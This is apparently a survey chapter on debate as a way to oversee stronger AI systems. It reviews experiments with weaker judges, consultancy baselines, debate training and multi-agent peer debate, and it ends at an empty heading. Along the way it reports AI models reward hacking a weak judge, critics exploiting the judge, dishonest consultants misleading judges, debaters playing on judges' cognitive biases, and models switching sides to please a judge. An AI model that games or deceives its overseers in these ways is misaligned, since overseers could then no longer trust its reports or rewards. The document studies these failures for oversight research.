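Proofs about debate rest on assumptions about the debaters and the judge that may not hold in practice. Researchers have therefore staged debates on questions with known answers and counted how often a weaker judge gets them right. The results depend on whether the judge is weaker because it lacks evidence, has less skill or starts with a false belief, and on what the researchers compare debate with.

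### The first experiments hid a text

The experiments of 2022 to 2024 used models that are now several generations old, but later studies still build on their designs. Most of the earlier experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Two debaters read a science-fiction story, then one argues for the right answer to a question and the other for a wrong one. The judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the story.

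In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported better results in 2023 from longer debates between people, most of them members of a university debate team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. To make it more persuasive, they generated 16 versions of each argument and had a model pick the most convincing. The table shows how often judges were right in the two studies.

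| Year | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In the 2023 study, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

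Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Persuasive skill helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong answer. This supports what Irving and colleagues claimed, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when debaters can refute the lie with a quotation.

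### Access to evidence or checking of reasoning

A judge could close this kind of gap by reading the story. In the 2024 study, model judges that did so were right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% after a debate. The debaters therefore help mainly by finding the passages that matter. The judge then has to understand only a few sentences of fiction, which it can do easily.

Someone overseeing a more capable system may have the whole proof or program and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Experiments that hide a text from the judge don't test whether debate helps in that situation.

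It does test something useful, because nobody has time to read everything a capable system reads or writes. The judges of the 2023 human debates saw only 3.5% of each story on average. But the result depends on quotations the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer would be correct.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions, three with a hidden article and six without, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strengths acted as judges.

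Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy in every type of task, but it did not always improve on a judge answering alone. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though all of them were more accurate when they could read the article instead. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5. It made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

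### How the consultancy baseline affects the comparison

Consultancy was a weak baseline in these experiments because the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. In the 2023 study, the researchers chose this as a worst case, in which human raters can't tell true answers from false ones and training rewards whatever sounds true.

Judge accuracy depends heavily on whether the researchers assign the consultant's answer or the consultant chooses it. A judge who believes everything the consultant says is right 50% of the time if the researchers assign the answers at random. If the consultant chooses its own answer, this judge is right as often as the consultant, which was 88% of the time for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the hidden-article questions.

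Open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, lets the consultant choose which answer to argue for. Kenton and colleagues approximated it by keeping only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. Judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it chose and an opponent must defend the other. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

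So whether consultancy or debate gives more accurate verdicts depends on how often the expert is right. Suppose that a judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 10% of wrong ones after open consultancy, and accepts 85% and rejects 50% after open debate. If the expert is right 88% of the time, the judge is right 85% of the time with consultancy and 81% with debate. If the expert is right 60% of the time, the judge is right 61% of the time with consultancy and 71% with debate. In the actual experiment, open consultancy produced more accurate verdicts than open debate on the hidden-article questions, where the expert was seldom wrong.

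### Judging code and puzzles with nothing hidden

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a test in which the judge could see everything and the consultant could always choose its answer. They used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

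A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. Another copy of the same model, the critic, decides whether to agree and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same procedure without the critic.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1 because a judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy. The F1 score for a verdict is high only if the judge gives that verdict to most of the solutions that deserve it and to few others. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves all 100 is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41, because it catches no errors. A judge who approves 60 right solutions and 10 wrong ones is right 80% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 76. A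 gain in macro-F1 can therefore be much larger than the gain in accuracy.

The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how many points of macro-F1 debate added compared with open consultancy.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
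| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but the two small differences are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to 7.3 points but remained significant. Giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on the code problems, so the benefit does not come merely from having more text to read.

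Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. For the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. A lone consultant made judges more willing to agree, whether the solution was right or wrong, while a critic gave them a specific fault to check.

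Approving wrong solutions matters most if the verdicts are used for training, because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning. Rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward.

### When a critic helps the judge

The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain which pairs benefited from debate. On code, the debater solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the judge in both the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, but only the larger Qwen pair benefited. In the smaller Qwen pair, the gap was 13 points and debate had no effect.

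Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that did distinguish the successful pairs from the others. First, the critic must be better at recognising correct solutions than the judge is when the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The critics in the three successful pairs were better, while the other two critics had no useful advantage. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for a pair to succeed.

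The second condition is that the judge must check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The judges in the successful pairs had done so in 91% to 100% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, these two judges tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it.

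The experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone, because it had only five pairs and the two conditions either both held or both failed in each. It does suggest a check developers could make before relying on debate, which is to measure both conditions on a sample of problems with known answers.

Debate also seems to have helped the successful judges do better than they would have by looking at the solution alone. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, and the critic's was higher than that of a judge who saw no arguments. A developer could get about the same score by using the critic's verdict directly, but would need the judge if the critic might be dishonest. The experiment shows little about judging a dishonest critic, because these critics chose their own side and had not been trained to win.

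Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling a single answer, one critique can therefore replace a debate and takes less computation.

### Claims about science, judged by people

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) studied judges who start with a false belief, rather than judges who lack a text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were people recruited through an online platform, and each answered before and after seeing one debate. About half began with a false general belief, for instance that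 supersonic aircraft never existed.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after) when the researchers assigned the consultant's side.

The gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50% accuracy. Random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy to 50%, so more than half of the gain could come from people giving up a false belief without finding the truth. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people. With groups this small, chance could explain both the difference between 57.6% and 50% and the 9-point difference between the groups' final scores.

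Other results in the same study make a real effect more plausible. When Carro and colleagues combined these judgements with those of people who had seen a debate before a group discussion, 61.3% were right. Accuracy rose to 74% among people who were at least 75% confident. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text experiment, human judges who were at least that confident were right 94% of the time. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in both experiments, but a much better one when judges could rely on checked quotations.

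In another group, the judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. In this group, 58.4% were right, almost the same as for statements the debaters had discussed. The result is not significantly better than chance, but it could mean that the debate changed people's general beliefs.

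Combining several people's answers worked better. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that debaters can exploit human judges' cognitive biases to shift verdicts towards their own side, whether or not it is right (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026).

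### The same claims, judged by models

Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates. The models often knew the facts already, so in some runs the researchers instructed half the judges to hold a true general belief and the other half a false one. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the debate.

| Judge | No belief assigned | True or false belief assigned |
|---|---|---|
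| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |

The results are more mixed than the claim in the paper's title, that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate. Three of these ten changes are statistically significant, and all three are gains. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. Much smaller models failed most clearly. Accuracy fell for all three that Carro and colleagues tested without assigned beliefs, including a drop from 72% to 48% for Gemma 3 4B.

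The comparison between people and models is also uneven. A judge who is already right 85% of the time can improve by at most 15 points after a debate but can get much worse. Models with assigned beliefs started at about 50%, much closer to people, and ended between 51% and 61%, close to the people's 57.6%. But being told to hold a belief is not the same as having one. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint and also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, and they may have had trouble doing both.

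The assigned beliefs persisted more strongly than average scores show. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, but when it was assigned a false belief, it was right only 20% of the time after the debate, compared with 4% before.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged both debates and consultancies. After debates, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it had a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it had a false one. After consultancies, it fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one. This may be because a debate always contains arguments for what the judge already believes, whereas a lone consultant pushes every judge towards the same answer. On average the two effects cancelled out, and debate did no better than consultancy.

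Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus after the debate lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. The loss came mainly from panels where the majority had started with the true belief.

### What happens when debate is part of training

The experiments so far measure verdicts on debates between models that were not trained to debate as part of the experiment. The original proposal was to use such verdicts as rewards in training, which could teach debaters to exploit the judge's errors. Raising a reward this way, instead of by doing the task better, is called reward hacking.

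In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported a direct test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. They compared three versions:

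- One turn: the solver gives a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is right.
- Two turns: a critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
- Three turns: the solver also replies to the critic.

The same model learns to play both the solver and the critic. The judge votes eight times on each exchange, and the solver's reward is the share of votes it wins. If the solver wins six of the eight, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

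The researchers scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth. A score of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance. The judge in the earlier example, who approves 60 of 70 right solutions and 10 of 30 wrong ones, would score 0.52.

With one turn, the solver's reward kept rising as it got better at winning approval, but its accuracy in mathematics eventually fell. The judge's score declined steadily. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

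Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Staying at the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop. The drawback is that debate training took more steps to reach its peak.

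### A weaker judge and a harder test

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to be able to solve the problems itself. Three turns worked best for both the judge's score and the solver's accuracy, followed by two and then one. With three turns, the solver did nearly as well as it had with the normal judge and two turns. With the normal judge, one critique was already enough to maintain the judge's performance, and a third turn gave no advantage.

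In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a peak similar to that of a solver with normal instructions. This is encouraging, although an instruction is probably easier to override than an aim a model acquired in earlier training.

The good results also depended on carefully limiting the critic. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

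A further experiment suggests that the judge limits what a critic can achieve. When the researchers trained the critic on the known answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. Recognizing that a solution is wrong is therefore much easier for the critic than convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong.

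### As the gap in ability grows

Debate is only a long-term solution if it continues to work as the debaters become more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied this. According to Elasky and colleagues, the study compared four games between an overseer and the system it oversees: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

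They measured the difference in Elo points, a rating system from chess. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games out of eleven. They also considered nested oversight, in which each model that passes inspection helps to oversee a stronger one. Smaller steps make each inspection easier, but a failure at any step can undermine the rest. Suppose one large step succeeds 50% of the time and each of two independent smaller steps succeeds 80% of the time. The nested version then succeeds 64% of the time. If each smaller step succeeds only 70% of the time, the nested version succeeds 49% of the time and has no advantage.

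Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. A judge as able as the debaters may not need them, and a much weaker one can't follow their arguments. The fall in accuracy of Gemma 7B in 2024 and of Gemma 3 4B in 2026 fits this idea. Human judges are harder to place on the same scale, because they may answer questions about supersonic aircraft less accurately than a small model but still be better at weighing arguments. None of the experiments with human judges varied only the gap in ability.

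### Why the results conflict

The two hidden-text studies got different results for AI debaters. In 2023, human judges were no more accurate with GPT-4 debaters than with GPT-4 consultants, but a year later judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with GPT-4 Turbo debaters than with consultants. Differences in debating skill probably explain much of the gap between the studies. The 2023 debaters quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as human debaters did, and about a third of what they quoted was repetition. The 2023 consultants were also poor liars, as judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. In the later study, Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of many arguments, which made the debaters more useful and dishonest consultants more likely to mislead judges.

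When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did better than consultancy for the judges Kenton and colleagues tested and for three of the five pairs Elasky and colleagues tested, but not for Claude Sonnet 4 in Carro and colleagues' work. That last result comes from a single model, which either already knew most of the answers or had been told to believe something false. The critic's freedom to choose a side may also matter. If a critic is usually right, the judge can learn from its disagreement even without following the argument. When researchers assign the sides, each answer always has one debater, so the judge can learn only from what the debaters say.

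Findings also differ on whether a debate needs more than one exchange. Extra turns made no difference for Kenton and colleagues or for Elasky and colleagues, but a third turn helped the weakened judge in the training experiment. The solver in that experiment had practised replying to a critic who was trying to win, unlike the debaters in the other two studies. The judge had also lost much of its ability to check the solution without help. In the human debates of 2023, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

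This weakened judge benefited from debate, although very weak judges such as Gemma 7B didn't. The difference may be that it was a fairly capable model with little room to reason, whereas models such as Gemma 7B were weak in every respect. A judge that can't solve a problem may still benefit from debate if it can follow an argument about the solution.

Training with a critic reduced reward hacking in the study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, but reward hacking got worse in the study by Wells and colleagues (2026). Both groups trained models on mathematics with a weaker judge, and solvers became more accurate in both studies. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its easier problems before training and was limited in how long it could reason. The critic therefore had fewer real errors to find and less room to find them,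 so misleading the judge may have been the easier way to win.

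## Does it help if the debaters differ in knowledge or opinion?

In most of the recent experiments with weaker judges, the debaters were copies of one model. Copies learned from the same data, so if one has a false belief, the other probably has it too and can't correct it. This suggests debate should work better between agents that know different things.

Differences between models can also help without debate, because a majority vote cancels many of their mistakes if those mistakes are unrelated. Debate can add more when the majority is wrong and a minority has evidence of the error. Suppose two of three models answer that a carmaker never recalled a certain airbag, but the third has read the recall notice. A vote gives the wrong answer, but in a debate the third model could quote the notice and lead the others to change their answers. However, a model that has misread the notice could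 also argue confidently and lead the other two to abandon a right answer.

Researchers have made debaters differ in four ways:

- Training: the debaters are different models, which learned from different data or by different methods.
- Persona: copies of one model get instructions to adopt different characters or styles of reasoning.
- Documents: each debater receives facts that the others lack.
- Belief: the debaters favour different answers before the debate starts.

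### When can talking add information?

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if all agents have the same evidence and no outside help, their messages can't contain more information about the answer than that evidence does. Talking can add information only if some of the evidence is private. In one example, three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. Knowing two of the digits doesn't help, because the third could still change the answer, but knowing all three settles it.

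The proof concerns a perfect reasoner. Real models miss things in their own prompts, so more attempts may help them. One way to use extra attempts is to have models read each other's answers. Another, called self-consistency, is to ask one model the same question several times and take a majority vote. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so if the debate beats a single answer, the reason could be the exchange or just the eight extra attempts.

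Theorists have reached different conclusions about whether exchanging answers improves accuracy, as *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains. In a model by Choi and colleagues (2025), each agent moves its belief towards the answers it receives. If every agent gives the right answer 60% of the time, on average 60% of the answers each agent receives are right, so its average belief in the right answer stays at 60%. Hu and colleagues (2025) instead assume that a hidden concept governs the agents' responses, and prove that debate can then be more accurate than a majority vote.

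A calculation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how debate could help some groups and harm others. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 5% of those who are right. A group in which 70% are right improves to 72.5%, but a group in which 90% are right falls to 87.5%. The break-even point is a group in which 20/(20 + 5), or 80%, are right. The calculation assumes that these rates stay the same however many peers are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion.

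### Peer debate against repeated sampling

Many reported gains shrink when the baseline also gets several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies of communicating agents and found 123 comparisons in which the agents beat a single answer. In 53 of these, the agents did not beat a baseline that sampled several answers. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate between five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the answers those five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time.

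Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested whether differences between the agents change this. They used 23 small models that anyone can download, five tasks and more than 5,500 runs. They varied the models, their personas and their temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They compared every debate with a control that generated the same number of answers without discussion.

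The table shows the results for three copies of one model debating for three rounds. The figures are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 23 models. For the biographies, they are the percentage of checkable claims that were correct.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine independent answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
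| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 | 51.8 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on the middle three tasks. Nine independent answers did about as well as debate on the first three tasks and better on the last two. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) because the agents had to read one another's answers.

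Using different models didn't give debate an advantage either. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote on nine answers from the same models. Debates were right 88.4% of the time and votes 89.4%, and the gap was similar on a second set of problems. Varying the temperature made no significant difference. Accuracy depended mainly on how good the team's members were, ranging from 93.7% for teams of strong models to 75.6% for teams of weak ones.

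One result supports the idea that different models correct each other. When the majority answer was wrong after the first round, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. But variety also helped when models answered independently and then voted. In the 19 cases where a debating team of weak or middling models beat its own best member by at least 10 points, the average gain was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote.

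Debate significantly beat the vote for only one kind of team, which had five agents running four models, with the weakest model used twice. This team gained 2.8 points on the academic questions. This was one of about twenty comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that may have affected other studies. Some debates exceeded the models' memory limits, and the models returned blank answers, which counted as wrong. Debate between copies appeared to do 1.8 points worse than sampling before the researchers corrected this, but the difference was almost zero afterwards.

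Other studies have found little benefit from mixing models. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), teams of different models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, only occasionally beat the best team of copies of a single model. The paper's explanation is that different models don't necessarily reason differently.

### How a group loses a right answer

Discussion can make agents too similar. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate between copies of Qwen2.5-32B with self-correction, in which each copy reviews its own answer alone. On hard arithmetic problems, self-correction was right 63.0% of the time and debate 58.6%, although debate used about three times as many tokens. By the third round, the debating agents agreed almost completely, so a final vote had few differing answers to choose between. The 32-billion-parameter model also conformed more than a 7-billion-parameter version, but the test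 was small, with three runs of 100 problems.

*SLMJury* found a similar problem when small models debated whether a student's answer was correct. Although the agents had the reference answer, debate never did better than its strongest member working alone. The best debate was 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.8% for the same model alone, and the best debate between different models reached only 84.5%. *SLMJury* suggests that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other agents little to examine, so a confident wrong verdict can displace a right one. The result also fits the break-even calculation, since a group that is already right almost 88% of the time has more right verdicts to lose through persuasion than wrong ones to correct.

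Qian found the opposite problem on opinion questions, where agents expressed plenty of disagreement but rarely changed their answers. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But in every configuration, at least 92% of final answers matched the initial ones.

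Mixing models made the agents disagree much more often, but they changed their answers only slightly more often. In two-member debates with hostile instructions, models from different families leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model. They switched answers after 4.8% of turns, compared with 4.1% for copies. Frequent objections therefore don't show that the agents reconsidered their answers. Keeping an opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because these questions have no correct answers.

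### Results in favour of debate

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *Hear Both Sides*) got better results by choosing which messages the agents read. After each round, a filter picks the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority. For example, if two agents say A and one says B, those who said A see the argument for B instead of each other's repetition of A, while the agent who said B sees everything.

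With four agents, this method did better on average than a vote on their initial answers, for all four models tested.

| Model | Vote on initial answers | Ordinary debate | Debate with selected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

The comparison is biased towards debate. The vote uses four answers, while the debate uses those four, up to eight more from two further rounds, and the filter. Nguyen and colleagues also report the better of the two rounds, but a user without an answer key couldn't tell which round that was. A vote on twelve answers might have done as well as the debate.

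Comparing the two filters is fairer because both involve similar work. On arithmetic, the smallest model reached 74.7% accuracy when the answers that disagreed were kept and 68.0% when similar ones were kept. The next larger model reached 79.7% and 73.0%, but the results varied so much between runs that this difference is uncertain. On formal logic, the differences were about one percentage point or less. Selecting disagreement may therefore improve debate without making it better than sampling. All the agents in a debate were copies of one model, so the experiment tests the effect of preserving different attempts at an answer, not different expertise.

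Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported gains from mixing models and recommended it for future debate systems. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, they did not report a comparison at matched tokens or matched cost. The mixed-team votes in Ferreira and colleagues' study provide the missing kind of control, and the gain there came from combining the models' answers and did not require discussion.

Agents might also make better use of each other's responses if they were trained for debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training a single model both to solve problems alone and to choose between conflicting solutions. Ferreira and colleagues used models that weren't specifically trained for debate, so their results don't show whether such training would help.

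### Why a persona does not create expertise

A human airbag engineer has read reports and run tests that other people haven't. Telling a model that it is an airbag engineer doesn't give it what the engineer learned from them. The instruction may change the model's style, its standards or which of its existing knowledge it uses, but copies of the model with different instructions still have the same gaps in their knowledge.

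Ferreira and colleagues tested 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they ranked all 19,600 possible groups of three by how differently the model represented the personas internally. They then tested eleven groups, from the most similar to the most varied. If variety were the problem, three nearly identical personas should have done the least harm.

Compared with a debate without personas, groups of agents with the most similar personas lost 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on common sense. Groups with the most varied personas lost less. More varied personas didn't lead to more disagreement in the agents' first answers, so the agents had no more differences of opinion to debate.

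The personas were mostly personalities and styles of reasoning, not professions matched to the questions, so the experiment leaves open whether a relevant persona would help. Larger models may also cope better with personas. Llama-4-Scout, the largest model tested, did better in debates with varied personas than with sampling on two tasks, by 4 and 2 points.

A persona can also change the standard a model applies. In *SLMJury*, instructions to be lenient reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy as a judge from 86.8% to 76.6%, because the model accepted more wrong answers. Qwen3-14B hardly changed under any of six personas.

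On a gameboard, giving an agent more votes because its prompt describes it as an expert would have the same effect as accepting a false claim to know a topic. Measured accuracy is a better basis for weighting votes. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each model's vote by how often it answered correctly on its own, voting's advantage over debate grew.

### When each agent has different facts

Giving agents different documents creates a real difference in knowledge. Psychologists have used this approach since the 1980s in "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know.

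*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the method to language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench. For example, three agents might have to choose between two cars. All of them know that the first is cheaper and has more room. One agent also knows that its brakes failed a test, another that its airbags did, and the third that its seat belts did. The shared facts favour the first car, but all the facts together favour the second. The agents don't know whether the others have different information.

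The benchmark also gives one agent all the facts, to check that the problem is solvable. If this agent succeeds but the group fails, the group did not share or use its information properly. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models fail in many of the same ways as human groups on these tasks. To solve them, agents have to mention their private facts, recognise the importance of facts that others share, and avoid settling on an answer too early.

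Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether debate helps one open-weight model with a hidden-profile task. Debate between agents with different facts beat a method that combined separate answers, which used fewer resources. But debate did worse than guessing among the four options, and worse than a placebo in which the messages didn't match the problem. The gain over separate answers therefore can't be credited to the agents sharing their facts.

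These agents shared a goal. Debaters who want to win have another reason to withhold facts, as Paul did when he hid that engineers check the newspaper's stories.

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) mathematically compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI system's ratings guide training. The paper represents each debater's knowledge as a subspace, the equivalent of a line or plane in a space with many dimensions. The angles between the subspaces measure how much the debaters' knowledge differs. If both debaters learned from the same data, the angles are zero and debate has no advantage over AI feedback.

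Young distinguishes shared knowledge, knowledge that only one side has, and knowledge useful only in combination. In the car example, one agent might know that a fault occurs only below freezing, and the other that the buyer lives somewhere cold. Neither fact alone counts against the car. Young finds that strong incentives to win can stop debaters from combining such facts. An agent that wants the sale would keep quiet about the fault, and its opponent might never learn why the climate matters. The theory depends on how well the angles reflect knowledge, since two models could represent the same fact differently.

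Less adversarial rules may therefore suit agents with different knowledge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models look for the exact point on which they disagreed, examine the evidence and agree if they could. Less expert judge models were right 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. The method changes both the debaters' aims and the steps they follow, so either change could explain the gain. It also loses some of the protection that adversarial debate provides, because two cooperating models can agree on the same mistake.

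### Arguing for or against a belief

When researchers assign sides, a debater may have to defend an answer it considers wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested what difference this makes on subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models each question five times, then asked it in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

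All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. Across repeated debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, even though the debaters changed. If most language models have similar moral views, the side a debater believes is also the side the judge prefers before the debate begins.

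A separate test makes this explanation more plausible. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's own belief, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. The debaters could evidently argue well for positions they didn't hold, although GPT-5-chat may have been biased.

Letting debaters choose their sides doesn't guarantee that they will argue for what they believe. Carro and colleagues told models about a judge whose character conflicted with the models' opinions, and the models often switched to the side they expected this judge to like. They rarely switched without the description. An organiser who wants sincere choices should therefore tell the debaters nothing about the judge. If the organiser assigns the sides, each model should argue both, so that an advantage from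 belief doesn't always help the same answer. Speaking order also needs balancing, because the judge favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns.

Swapping sides can't correct a belief that both debaters share. If both debaters and the judge wrongly believe that a car is safe, whichever debater is assigned to argue that it is unsafe may be less persuasive.

### Both debaters expect to win

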